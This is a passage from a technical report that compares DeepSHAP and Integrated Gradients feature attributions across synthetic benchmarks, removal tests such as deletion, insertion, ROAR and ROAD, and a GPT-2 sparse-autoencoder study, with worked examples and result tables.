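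IG failed with a black reference and passed with a background-color reference. DeepSHAP used only a black reference, which makes it the same as DeepLIFT. Both methods explained the probability after the softmax. Zhang and colleagues plot how the scores vary between images but do not report whether the gap between DeepSHAP and IG exceeds that variation.

### How much of the result comes from the reference

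IG's improvement with the background color as the reference is partly automatic, because background pixels then match the reference and get zero attribution, which makes precision perfect when signs are ignored. IG's failure with a black reference is also weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the scoring treats the background as irrelevant even though it affects the output compared with black. A black image activates the channels for unfamiliar colors at every pixel, and changing a pixel from black to the background color turns them off there.

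Zhang and colleagues do not report how many integration steps they used, though the number could matter a great deal in this network. The detector for a red value of 255 responds only once the value exceeds 254, in the last 1/255 of the way from black. With 50 evenly spaced steps, at most one would fall in that stretch.

*AttributionLab* tests DeepSHAP with the background color as its reference only on a simpler task, in which the network counts white pixels on a black image and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. With a black reference, DeepSHAP and IG both reached nearly perfect precision and recall. This is little evidence about which is better, because the irrelevant pixels again equal the reference and the relevant ones all have the same effect.

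### Where the wrong signs could come from

Zhang and colleagues do not identify the cause of DeepSHAP's sign errors. The black reference may be partly responsible. Changing a pixel from black to the winning color adds one to that color's count, but it also switches off the channels for unfamiliar colors, whose random weights could make the total effect negative. Some of the signs counted as wrong could then be correct relative to black.

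Another of their experiments suggests that this is not the whole explanation. They turned random sets of pixels black and compared the effect on the output with the sum of those pixels' attributions. DeepSHAP's sums were negatively correlated with the effects, even though its reference was also black.

The softmax is another possible source of error. Suppose the counts for two colors are 5 and 0 on a reference with unfamiliar colors, and 9 and 6 on the input. The first color's count rises by 4, but its probability falls from 0.993 to 0.953. If the software applies the Rescale rule to each class separately, the ratio of the change in probability to the change in count is −0.04/4 = −0.01, and every pixel that raised the first count gets a negative attribution. The attributions still add up to the change in probability, so the completeness check would not reveal the error.

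*XAI-Units* found a related fault in Captum's version of DeepLIFT. In one of its hand-built networks, some features add the same amount to every logit and so don't affect the probabilities. IG correctly gave these features zero attribution. DeepLIFT's error averaged 62.9 over five trials, with a standard deviation of 80.5. Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended explaining the logits and subtracting each feature's average contribution over the classes. Captum's code subtracted this average when explaining probabilities but not when explaining logits. Explaining the logits with the subtraction reduced the error to zero. On a network trained for the same task, the faulty version's error was only 0.002, so testing that network alone would not have revealed the problem.

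On the other seven tests with tabular data, DeepLIFT and IG had the same scores to three decimal places on the hand-built networks. On the trained networks, their scores differed by much less than the standard deviations. Both methods used one reference, so these tests do not cover DeepSHAP with many references. The results support the earlier mathematical finding that the two algorithms often agree on simple networks. On the task with canceling features, both were less accurate than an estimate of the Shapley values by sampling, with an error of 0.175 compared with 0.055.

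*XAI-Units* also tested the methods on images of shapes on textured backgrounds, measuring the share of the attribution that fell on the shape. With a convolutional network and balanced backgrounds, DeepLIFT scored 0.944 and IG 0.949, with standard deviations near 0.05. With a vision transformer, DeepLIFT scored 0.708 and IG 0.675, a gap larger than either standard deviation, but this comparison probably did not test DeepLIFT's rules. DeepLIFT's score and standard deviation (0.024) were identical to those of gradient times input, which suggests that Captum replaced few or none of the transformer's gradients.

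### Planted features in tabular data

*AGOP-IxG*, from May 2026, compares DeepSHAP and IG on larger trained networks. It generates three datasets, each with 5,000 examples, 20 features and three classes. Each class has a score calculated from a few features, and the label is the class with the highest score after noise is added. The linear task uses weighted sums of five features, the sparse task uses formulas such as sin(x₀) + x₁², and the interaction task uses formulas such as x₀x₁ + x₂. The networks have four hidden layers and classified 92%, 85% and 84% of the test examples correctly on the three tasks, respectively.

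As in the timing comparison, DeepExplainer used 200 references and IG used 50 steps with one reference, the average of the training data. Both explained the predicted class, and IG used that class's logit. The benchmark took the absolute value of every attribution, so sign errors like those in *AttributionLab* would not count against a method. It scored only correctly classified examples and repeated everything with four random seeds.

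The table gives means and standard deviations for three measures. Rank correlation compares the method's ranking of the features with the correct ranking. Top-feature precision is the overlap between the method's top features and the correct ones. Noise share is the fraction of the attribution given to irrelevant features, so lower is better.

| Task | Measure | DeepSHAP | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Rank correlation | 0.642 ± 0.047 | 0.559 ± 0.061 |
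| Linear | Top-feature precision | 0.801 ± 0.055 | 0.685 ± 0.067 |
| Linear | Noise share | 0.160 ± 0.019 | 0.245 ± 0.037 |
| Sparse | Rank correlation | 0.511 ± 0.004 | 0.403 ± 0.008 |
| Sparse | Top-feature precision | 0.515 ± 0.004 | 0.441 ± 0.005 |
| Sparse | Noise share | 0.409 ± 0.016 | 0.453 ± 0.009 |
| Interaction | Rank correlation | 0.466 ± 0.004 | 0.432 ± 0.003 |
| Interaction | Top-feature precision | 0.478 ± 0.007 | 0.463 ± 0.009 |
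| Interaction | Noise share | 0.496 ± 0.003 | 0.526 ± 0.006 |

DeepSHAP did better in all nine rows. Every gap is larger than either method's standard deviation, and six are larger than the two standard deviations combined. This is the clearest result in DeepSHAP's favor among the tests with known answers. But *AGOP-IxG* did not run IG with the same 200 references as DeepSHAP, so the advantage could come from the references, the algorithm or both.

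The rank correlations look worse than they are because many features tie at zero in the right answer, which keeps the achievable maximum below 1. On the linear task, 15 of the 20 features tie, but a real method gives them small, unequal attributions, so its correlation can't exceed 0.76 even if it ranks the five relevant features perfectly. On the sparse task, only two or three features enter the score of any one class, which lowers the maximum to between 0.52 and 0.62. DeepSHAP's 0.511 is therefore close to the best possible result.

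The right answers are also open to question. For the two nonlinear tasks, *AGOP-IxG* calculates them by multiplying each feature by the gradient of the true score, which can misstate contributions. For x₀x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1, 1), this formula gives each feature a third of the credit. With a zero reference, both IG and the Shapley value give half to x₂ and a quarter to each of the others, so even an exact calculation by either method would lose points. The networks may also use features that the scoring counts as irrelevant. Training determines only the differences between logits, so the logit for one class can legitimately depend on features that affect only another class's true score.

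### The retraining test

*AGOP-IxG* also includes a retraining test, known as ROAR (remove and retrain), on two real datasets. A trained network can lose accuracy on altered inputs simply because they look strange to it. The retraining test avoids this by training a new network on the altered data:

1. Compute attributions for the training examples and average their absolute values to rank the features.
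2. Replace the top 5% of features with their average values in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new network from scratch and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with the top 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%.

The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of features removed. A lower area means accuracy fell faster, so the ranking put more useful features at the top. On census data for predicting income, IG scored 0.3940 ± 0.0011 and DeepSHAP 0.3974 ± 0.0023. On credit card data for predicting default, IG scored 0.3813 ± 0.0039 and DeepSHAP 0.3755 ± 0.0025. Each method scored better on one dataset, and neither gap exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations. Averaged over the curve, the gaps are about 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

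The test is a poor guide to individual explanations because it averages attributions over the whole dataset and ignores their signs. It also measures how well a new network can learn without the removed features, not which features the original network used. If two columns are identical and the original network uses only one, a faithful attribution ranks that column first. Removing it does not lower accuracy, because the new network can use the other. Something like this may have happened with the census data, where accuracy rose from 81.5% to about 82% after the top 5% to 10% of features, as ranked by either method, were removed.

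### Correlated features

In *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Fluri studied correlation directly. Fluri tested IG, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, LIME and Shapley value sampling, but not DeepSHAP, so the results apply only to the core algorithms with a single reference. The data had 20 to 35 features, and the target was a weighted sum of some of them plus noise, squeezed between 0 and 1 by a sigmoid. Fluri trained a small sigmoid network to predict the target, explained its single output with every feature's reference set to 1, and measured how much of the variation in the true weights the attributions explained. Fluri does not state the number of IG steps.

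With weak correlations and no irrelevant features, DeepLIFT's attributions explained 23.6% of the variation and IG's explained 18.6%. Allowing strong correlations lowered these figures to 17.4% and 12.9%. DeepLIFT also led by 1.3 to 3.0 percentage points in three harder settings. The figures for a fourth are unusable because its table repeats those from another setting. The standard deviations were around 10 points, so the difference is a poor guide to which method will do better on any one network. But DeepLIFT's average lead over 100 repetitions in the two settings without irrelevant features is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real.

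The scores could be low even if the attributions were mostly right, for two reasons. First, the networks explained only 42% to 61% of the variation in new data, against about 86% for a model given the correct formula, so they had not fully learned the weights used for scoring. Second, Fluri sums signed attributions over all the examples, using each feature's average as the reference. A feature with a positive weight gets positive attributions when it is above average and negative ones when it is below, so in a nearly linear network these would mostly cancel out however accurate they were.

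### Agreement with Shapley values

Some benchmarks take the Shapley value itself as the right answer. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, which uses artificial data because its distribution is known. This lets researchers calculate the model's expected output when any set of features is missing, which they could only approximate with real data. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) used XAI-Bench to test its own variant of IG against several other methods, including ordinary IG and DeepSHAP.

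Zhuo and Ge used data with five independent features, three of which determined a binary label, and explained the single output of a small network with tanh units. Ordinary IG used an all-zero reference. DeepSHAP and expected gradients, which they call Expected IG, drew references from the data. They do not give the number of references or integration steps for this experiment. The table also includes random attributions and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on many combinations of features. Higher scores are better for every metric except infidelity.

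| Method | Shapley agreement | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Retraining | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.060 | −0.033 | 0.458 | 0.332 | 0.034 |
| IG | 0.714 | 0.349 | 0.440 | 0.356 | 0.015 |
| Expected gradients | 0.814 | 0.596 | 0.470 | 0.365 | 0.014 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.821 | 0.380 | 0.488 | 0.357 | 0.014 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.901 | 0.370 | 0.435 | 0.340 | 0.015 |

Shapley agreement is the correlation between a method's attributions and the exact Shapley values, with signs included. It favors methods designed to approximate Shapley values, so KernelSHAP's first place is unsurprising. Even an exact IG calculation could score below 1. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues recommend this measure for methods whose stated goal is to approximate Shapley values, which includes DeepSHAP but not IG.

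The choice of references accounts for most of DeepSHAP's lead over ordinary IG on this measure. Drawing IG's references from the data raised its score from 0.714 to 0.814, closing 0.100 of the 0.107 gap. But KernelSHAP scored 0.901 with an all-zero reference, so the algorithm matters too.

Faithfulness has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this report. It is the correlation between the attributions and the size of the change in output when each feature alone is replaced by its expected value. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues take the absolute value of the change but not of the attribution. Suppose three features contribute −3, 2 and 1, and replacing each one changes the output by 3, 2 and 1 in absolute value. The correct attributions (−3, 2, 1) then score −0.76, while the incorrect attributions (3, 2, 1) would score 1. Differences between methods on this measure could therefore partly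 reflect how often their attributions are negative.

The monotonicity test adds features in order of attribution and counts how often consecutive features have effects in the expected order. Random attributions score better than ordinary IG on it, so it hardly separates good methods from bad ones here. The retraining test works as described above, except that XAI-Bench reports it so that higher is better. DeepSHAP and IG differ on it by only 0.001.

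To measure infidelity, the benchmark adds random noise to the features, multiplies each feature's attribution by its noise, and sums the products. The score is the average squared difference between this sum and the actual change in output. This score can penalize correct attributions. For f = 2x at x = 3 with reference 0, the correct attribution is 6. Noise of 0.1 changes the output by 0.2, but the attribution times the noise is 0.6. Using the gradient, 2, as the attribution would give a perfect score, because 2 times 0.1 is 0.2.

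Zhuo and Ge report no standard deviations. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues ran ten trials on similar data, and the standard deviations for their SHAP method were about 0.05 for faithfulness and retraining, 0.02 for Shapley agreement and infidelity, and 0.01 for monotonicity. Judged roughly by those figures, DeepSHAP's lead over ordinary IG is meaningful on Shapley agreement and monotonicity, but not on the other three measures. When both methods draw references from the data, they are nearly tied on Shapley agreement, while IG leads on faithfulness by 0.216.

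### Removal tests checked against known answers

*AttributionLab* also compared its known answers with removal tests, which researchers use on ordinary networks, where the right answer is unknown, because the tests work without one. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by F1 and then by three removal tests. One was the insertion score, which they calculated by restoring pixels to a black image.

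For the network that reacts erratically to unfamiliar colors, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.02 between insertion and F1, compared with 0.42 for a version without this reaction. These figures do not match the rankings in the paper's appendix, which give −0.36 and 0.76. The two versions also use different F1 scores, one for positive contributions only and the other ignoring signs. In both sets of figures, insertion agreed better with the known answers when the network did not react to black pixels.

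The change reversed the order of the two methods. In the network with the erratic reaction, insertion ranked IG first and DeepSHAP last of the eight methods. In the version without it, DeepSHAP came first and IG second.

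## Tests that remove features and watch the output

Removal tests change the features that an attribution ranks highly and measure how the output changes. They work on ordinary trained networks, but their results depend on what replaces a removed feature.

### How a removal test works

The most common version, known as deletion or pixel flipping, has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for one input and rank the features from highest to lowest.
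2. Replace the top-ranked feature with a supposedly neutral value and run the network again.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Average the outputs recorded along the way.

A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a lower average is better. Papers usually call this average the area under the curve, or AUC. The insertion score is computed by restoring features to a blank input, so a higher average is better.

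For example, the model f = 2a + 3b + c outputs 11 at the input (2, 2, 1). With a reference of zeros, the attributions are 4, 6 and 1, which ranks the features b, a, c. If the reference is instead the training data averages, and these are 0, 1 and 0, the attributions are 4, 3 and 1, which ranks the features a, b, c. The table gives scores for both rankings with two replacement values.

| Replacement | Ranking | Output after one, two and three removals | Score (lower is better) |
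|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | b, a, c | 5, 1, 0 | 2.00 |
| Zeros | a, b, c | 7, 1, 0 | 2.67 |
| Training averages | b, a, c | 8, 4, 3 | 5.00 |
| Training averages | a, b, c | 7, 4, 3 | 4.67 |

Each ranking scores better when the test replaces features with the values that served as its reference. This advantage comes from the references rather than the algorithm, because IG and DeepSHAP agree exactly on a linear model if they use the same references. A study that ran IG from zeros and DeepSHAP over the training data would therefore find IG better when features are replaced with zeros and DeepSHAP better when they are replaced with values from the training data. Chen and colleagues' removal test on older men had the same bias.

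Deletion also ignores the sizes of the attributions, so values of 6, 4 and 1 get the same score as values of 100, 2 and 1. Sensitivity-n, a measure from Ancona and colleagues, does use the sizes. It removes random sets of n features and correlates the sum of their attributions with the fall in the output. Completeness guarantees that the two match when all the features are replaced with their reference values, but it doesn't guarantee this for smaller sets.

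### Choosing the replacement

No replacement is neutral for every feature. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) describes the faults of three common choices for images. The average color barely changes pixels that were already close to it, and a large patch of that color can still show the outline of the object it covers. Random noise destroys more information but adds sharp contrasts between neighboring pixels. Blurring avoids these contrasts but may leave enough of the original for the network to recognize.

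Altering an image can also confuse the network in ways that favor some attributions over others. Several hundred gray dots scattered over a photograph of a dog may lower the output wherever they fall, so an attribution that spreads its top-ranked pixels widely could score better than one that correctly picks out the dog's head. Gevaert and colleagues limit this effect in their deletion test by removing at most 15% of the pixels. Another remedy is to retrain the network on altered images, but the test then examines a different network. A third, ROAD (remove and debias), introduced in 2022, fills each gap with a slightly noisy average of the surrounding pixels, which makes the gaps harder for the network to detect.

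### Eights and threes

DeepSHAP's reputation for beating IG owes something to an early removal test. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, trained a network to tell handwritten 8s from 3s in the MNIST collection, which it did with 99.85% accuracy. They computed attributions for 100 test images, masked the top 10% of the pixels in each, and measured the change in log-odds:

Δ log-odds = log(p / (1 − p)) before masking − log(p / (1 − p)) after masking

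Here p is the network's output probability. A fall from 0.99 to 0.5 gives a change of about 4.6, and so does a fall from 0.9999 to 0.99, so the measure can be large even when the probability barely changes. A larger change is better.

DeepSHAP did best among the existing methods and about as well as CXPlain, which the paper introduces. IG and the plain gradient did relatively poorly. The gradient-based methods all took a similar time to run, so DeepSHAP was not obviously slower than the other two.

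The paper does not establish why DeepSHAP outperformed IG. Schwab and Karlen used the SHAP authors' code for DeepSHAP but wrote their own for IG. Their appendix omits IG's reference and number of steps, as well as the number of references for DeepSHAP. Ancona and colleagues had found IG and single-reference DeepLIFT very highly correlated on most networks, so a wide gap on a digit classifier is surprising. Different references, too few integration steps or the greater depth of this network could have caused it.

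Schwab and Karlen also ranked pixels by the absolute value of their attributions, so a pixel that counted strongly against the network's answer could rank as high as one that counted for it. Suppose three features of a linear model contribute 3, −4 and 2, for an output of 1. Even if the attributions are correct, ranking them by absolute value puts the −4 first, and removing that feature raises the output to 5. A method that correctly finds many negative contributions can therefore score worse than one that finds few.

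CXPlain had an advantage in this test. It is a second network trained to predict how much the classifier's error grows when each small block of the image is masked, and the removal test measures almost the same thing. This doesn't affect the comparison between IG and DeepSHAP, but it makes CXPlain a poor benchmark for either.

In a second test, Schwab and Karlen masked the 30% of pixels ranked most important in photographs of gorillas and zebras from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. LIME was the best existing method there, and IG again did poorly. They do not state in the text whether they scored DeepSHAP on these photographs, and their example maps for ImageNet leave it out. Chen and colleagues later cited the paper as evidence that DeepSHAP performs well on "MNIST and CIFAR images", although the second dataset was ImageNet. The clear evidence in *CXPlain* that DeepSHAP outperforms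 IG therefore comes from one network, one pair of digits and one masking level.

### Eight image datasets

Gevaert and colleagues ran a much broader test, covering 14 attribution methods and 13 measures of quality in their 2022 preprint. The 2024 journal version added three methods and one measure. Both versions used eight datasets, from MNIST digits and small color photographs to full-size photographs of objects and places. For each dataset, they trained or downloaded one network and explained its logits on 256 correctly classified images. They ran DeepSHAP and IG with the Captum library.

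Gevaert and colleagues did not test DeepSHAP and IG against each other, so their study does not settle which is better. They compared each method with random attributions, dividing the average difference in score by the standard deviation of the differences. They show the results for DeepSHAP and IG only as colored squares on a chart, without numbers. They describe DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and expected gradients as behaving alike. They also report that methods needing little computation came close to those needing much more on some datasets, and the preprint names the plain gradient and gradient times input as examples.

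A direct comparison of DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT isolates the effect of the references. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of the images for most measures. On CIFAR-10, the difference was much smaller. On MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of images for almost all measures, so averaging over many references gave worse results despite taking more computation. These percentages show how often a method scored better, not by how much. The average scores of the two methods were very similar on every dataset.

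The replacement value may have helped DeepLIFT. The main tests replaced pixels with the dataset's average color, which is 0 after the usual rescaling of images. Captum's DeepLIFT uses an all-zero reference unless the user chooses another. If Gevaert and colleagues kept that setting, DeepLIFT's reference was the same as the replacement value, as in the winning rows of the linear example. This match could explain the MNIST result, but DeepSHAP still won on ImageNet.

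Most of the measures agreed poorly with one another. Some removed pixels, others removed whole regions, and one counted how many features had to be removed before the predicted class changed. Agreement was higher when the measure stayed the same and only what replaced the removed features changed. The table gives these correlations for ImageNet, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Measure | Average color and blur | Average color and noise | Blur and noise |
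|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of pixels | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion of regions | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Removals needed to change the class | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Insertion of pixels | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Gevaert and colleagues conclude that different replacements mostly give redundant information, and they advise choosing one that suits the data. The correlations support this less than they appear to. Each one compares scores across images for a single method, and the table averages these correlations over the methods. An image with a very high initial logit tends to keep a high logit under any replacement, which raises the correlation. Two replacements could therefore give high scores to the same images but rank DeepSHAP and IG differently.

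The study also measured how consistently each test ranks the methods from one image to the next, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the same ranking every time. Most tests scored low, and insertion was among the worst, so a few example images give almost no evidence that one method is better than another. Rankings were most consistent on the two simplest datasets, MNIST and a similar set of clothing images.

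Because the measures agree so little, the choice of measure can decide which method wins. On ImageNet, the preprint compared DeepSHAP with Grad-CAM, which finds important regions from a network's last convolutional layer and produces a much coarser map. Grad-CAM won on most measures, but DeepSHAP won clearly on the deletion of regions and on the number of removals needed to change the class.

The journal version repeats the exercise on four tabular datasets, including census records and descriptions of emails. The methods' results were similar across datasets, but the correlations between measures again varied a lot. Counting removals until the class changes worked badly when there were only two classes, because an input with every feature at its average has roughly an even chance of staying in the original class. If it does stay, no ranking can change the prediction once every feature has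 been removed.

### Birds, farmland and burn scars

*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (Ma, Yang and Townsend, 2026) provides more direct evidence by running IG and DeepSHAP on the same three image networks. One network identifies bird species from color photographs. The other two read satellite images, which also record infrared light. One of these classifies land use from 13 spectral bands, and the other marks burned land from six. The paper also proposes a method, SSI, which scores each square of a grid separately in each band.

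Ma and colleagues summed the pixel attributions within each square and band, then removed these units in order of signed attribution. For insertion, they restored whole squares. They ran every test twice, once with each band's average as the replacement value and once with zero. IG used 300 steps and took the replacement value as its baseline, while DeepSHAP used 1,000 references.

| Network | Replacement | Deletion, IG | Deletion, DeepSHAP | Insertion, IG | Insertion, DeepSHAP |
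|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Average | 0.0112 | 0.0112 | 0.2895 | 0.2853 |
| Birds | Zero | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0832 | 0.0802 |
| Land use | Average | 0.2097 | 0.2078 | 0.6621 | 0.6614 |
| Land use | Zero | 0.1434 | 0.1444 | 0.4983 | 0.4963 |
| Burn scars | Average | 0.2160 | 0.2149 | 0.6291 | 0.6321 |
| Burn scars | Zero | 0.1785 | 0.1776 | 0.6140 | 0.6174 |

Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores are better for insertion. IG scores better in five of the twelve comparisons, DeepSHAP scores better in five, and two are ties. Every gap is less than half the standard deviation that the paper reports for either method. SSI's insertion score on the birds, with the average as replacement, is 0.7132, more than twice that of IG or DeepSHAP.

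The replacement value affected the results far more than the choice between IG and DeepSHAP did. Changing it from the average to zero lowered IG's insertion score on the birds by 0.206, about 50 times the largest gap between the two methods.

This is good evidence that neither method has a large advantage on these networks at this level of detail, but weaker evidence that their pixel maps are alike, because adding up attributions within a square cancels many small differences. The test may also have favored IG, since IG's reference always matched the replacement. DeepSHAP needed about 2,000 inputs per explanation to get the same result, while IG needed 300.

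On the burn-scar network, Ma and colleagues tested more methods and also ran ROAD. Both columns below show the result of removing the highest-ranked units first, so lower is better. Guided IG adapts IG's path to the input, and RISE scores regions by hiding random parts of the image.

| Method | Deletion, average as replacement | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 0.185 | 0.135 |
| Guided IG | 0.185 | 0.143 |
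| KernelSHAP | 0.210 | 0.170 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.215 | 0.133 |
| IG | 0.216 | 0.132 |
| RISE | 0.289 | 0.129 |

The network is the same in both columns, but the order of the methods nearly reverses. RISE rises from last place to first, and KernelSHAP falls from third place to last. Expected gradients leads IG and DeepSHAP by about three standard deviations on ordinary deletion but falls slightly behind both under ROAD. Several of the ROAD gaps are smaller than a standard deviation, so the exact order means little, but RISE clearly no longer trails by a large margin. IG and DeepSHAP stay next to each other in both columns.

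Expected gradients' many references probably don't explain its lead on ordinary deletion. DeepSHAP also used many references but did no better than plain IG, and Guided IG did as well as expected gradients.

Another 2026 paper, *Playing the Network Backward*, shows how much a method's settings can matter. It introduces a family of attribution methods and tests them on image networks, including a vision transformer. IG is one of its baselines, but the main results for the transformer leave it out. The SHAP method in those results is KernelSHAP, so the paper is not evidence about DeepSHAP.

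The paper chose each method's settings on 50 validation images and then scored the methods on 565 others. On pixel flipping, where lower is better, one of its new methods scored 7.48 with the settings that best located the labeled object and 6.78 with the settings that did best on removal tests. The best method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, scored 6.43, so changing the settings closed two-thirds of the gap. IG's reference and number of steps are also settings, as is DeepSHAP's set of references. Tuning them for only one method can give that method a lead, which may have happened in the BERTAgent comparison of IG with DeepLIFT.

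### G-DeepSHAP's results against slower methods

Chen and colleagues report that G-DeepSHAP is at least an order of magnitude faster than IME, KernelSHAP and LIME, and does as well or better on removal tests. Those three methods are model-agnostic, meaning they treat the model as a black box and run it on many altered inputs. These experiments did not compare G-DeepSHAP's speed or accuracy with IG's.

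Leaving IG out was reasonable because the experiments test explanations of chains of models that include decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. In one experiment, a neural network extracts features from images of digits and a set of trees decides whether the digit is a zero. Chen and colleagues replaced the top 10% of the positive pixels and, separately, the top 10% of the negative ones. If the attributions are good, the output should fall in the first case and rise in the second. They repeated the test 20 times, with five randomly drawn images each time. G-DeepSHAP beat KernelSHAP and LIME and did about as well as IME, in roughly a tenth of the time or less.

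Another experiment simulates a bank whose model takes in a fraud score from decision trees and a credit score from a neural network, with 22 original features in all. Chen and colleagues explained the predictions for 1,000 applicants and removed the top five positive or negative features. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as KernelSHAP and IME and was several orders of magnitude faster. It was about ten times faster than LIME and much more accurate than it.

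In a third experiment, the methods explained a mortality model's error rather than its predicted risk, so each attribution measured how much a feature increased or reduced that error. G-DeepSHAP was about a hundred times faster than the three other methods. It performed best when the test removed features that had reduced the error, and close to the best when the test removed features that had increased it.

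Two parts of this design would suit a comparison with IG. In the lending experiment, every method used 100 randomly drawn references, so none had the advantage of a larger sample. Testing positive and negative features separately can expose wrong signs that a ranking by absolute value would hide, such as those DeepSHAP produced in *AttributionLab*.

### What makes two removal results comparable

Two removal scores are comparable only if they come from the same network, inputs and output, with the same replacement. In the linear example, the best possible score is 2 with zeros as the replacement and 4.67 with training averages. The second score is higher only because the output is still 3 after every feature is replaced. Removing the features in random order would give an average score of 3.67 with zeros and 5.67 with training averages. If a paper reports the score of a random ranking, readers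 can see how much of a result is due to the attributions.

The size of the removed units and the share removed must also match. *CXPlain* masked a tenth of each digit in blocks of four pixels, Gevaert and colleagues removed up to 15% of single pixels, and Ma and colleagues removed whole squares in single bands. A method with noisy pixel attributions could do badly on single pixels but well on squares, because much of the noise cancels within each square. The signs of the attributions must also be treated the same way for both methods.

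To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the references, a study would run IG and DeepSHAP with the same references and score both using several replacement values for the removed features, including one that neither method used as a reference. If one method led with every replacement, the algorithm would probably be the reason, but a lead that appeared only when the replacement matched one method's reference would be a product of the test.

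The methods should also be compared image by image. For some images the predicted class changes after a few removals, while for others the output hardly changes, and this variation can hide a small but consistent difference between the methods' averages. Subtracting one method's score from the other's on each image removes most of this variation. Both the share of images on which each method scores better and the average difference are worth reporting, since DeepSHAP could beat DeepLIFT on most ImageNet images while their average scores stayed very similar.

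Of the studies that ran both methods, the one by Ma and colleagues comes closest to meeting these conditions. They used the same networks, images, units and replacements for IG and DeepSHAP, but different references, and they reported standard deviations for each method rather than for the difference between them.

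## Evidence from genomics, brain recordings and language models

Researchers often apply attribution methods to a network as a way to learn about a genome, a brain or a larger model. They therefore judge attributions by standards from their own field, such as whether the top-ranked DNA letters lie where proteins bind. Most of these standards test the network and the attribution method together, so a poor result can come from either.

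### Features inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested DeepSHAP and IG on features that sparse autoencoders extracted from GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. At each layer, GPT-2 Small represents a word as a list of 768 numbers that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts this list into a much longer one, almost all zeros, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. The entries in the longer list are called features, and many respond to one recognizable thing, such as a topic or a tone.

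Xie and Al-Moubayed used an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They recorded the features at the end of one-sentence movie reviews and trained a small classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier took 116 of the features as input, had one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs, and was about 73.5% accurate. They explained its logit on 2,000 reviews, using DeepExplainer with 100 references and IG with 50 steps from the mean of those references. For each method, they averaged over the reviews to get one score per feature. They then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

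The size of a feature's score correlated weakly with the size of its effect, with a rank correlation of 0.279 for DeepSHAP and 0.278 for IG. Both correlations remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. When Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the features at every word instead of only at the last word, the one the classifier reads, the correlations fell to 0.210 and 0.152 and were no longer significant. Neither method predicted the direction of the effects.

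The near-tie is weak evidence about how the two algorithms compare. Because the classifier has only one hidden layer and a linear output, IG and the Rescale rule give the same attributions whenever they share a reference. Apart from a small numerical error in IG, the only difference was that DeepSHAP averaged attributions over 100 references, while IG used the mean of those references. This difference alone reduced the rank correlation between their scores to 0.617.

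Averaging over reviews probably explains the failure to predict direction. The references and the explained reviews are random samples of the same collection, so positive and negative attributions mostly cancel, as they probably did in Fluri's tests. In a linear classifier, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean in the explained reviews and its mean in the references. If the weight is 2 and these means are 0.31 and 0.30, the average attribution is 0.02, but another random set of references with a mean of 0.32 would make it −0.02, so the sign depends on chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed's results for a linear classifier fit this explanation, because its weights predicted the direction of the effects with a correlation of 0.410, while the average attributions had a correlation of −0.054.

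The standard is also imperfect because the attributions explain the classifier, while the effects they are compared with are changes in GPT-2. If the classifier relies on a feature that GPT-2 does not use to choose between "wonderful" and "awful", a correct attribution will look wrong.

In another test in the study, Xie and Al-Moubayed either appended a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, with 100 pairs of sentences for each kind of edit. They measured how often a feature changed by the edit outranked another feature chosen at random, which would happen half the time by chance. The score was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

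These two figures are for SHAP attributions of individual sentences. The study gives a single shared result for the averaged scores of SHAP, IG and gradient times difference, which suggests it used the linear classifier, where the three methods coincide. So the test does not compare DeepSHAP with IG. The averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, also reached 0.792 on insertions, so the result does not show that the attributions reflect anything specific to a sentence.

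Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect. The reference may also contribute, because most features are zero most of the time, so a feature the deletion switches off is close to its average and gets little attribution.

### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

On the small classifier, the rank correlations between the methods' scores ranged from 0.42 (DeepSHAP and gradient times difference) to 0.80 (IG and gradient times difference). All were higher than any method's correlation with the measured effects. These three methods can agree and still be wrong because they all multiply a feature's difference from its reference by some kind of slope from the same network. A bad reference therefore distorts the scores from all three, as a black reference can for black pixels.

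Disagreement is more informative, because it limits how accurate both rankings can be. The correlation between DeepSHAP and IG was 0.617, so they cannot both have a correlation above 0.90 with any single correct ranking. If both had a correlation of 0.95 with it, their correlation with each other would be at least 2 × 0.95² − 1, or about 0.81. Both correlations with the correct ranking could still be zero.

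### Depression and brain recordings

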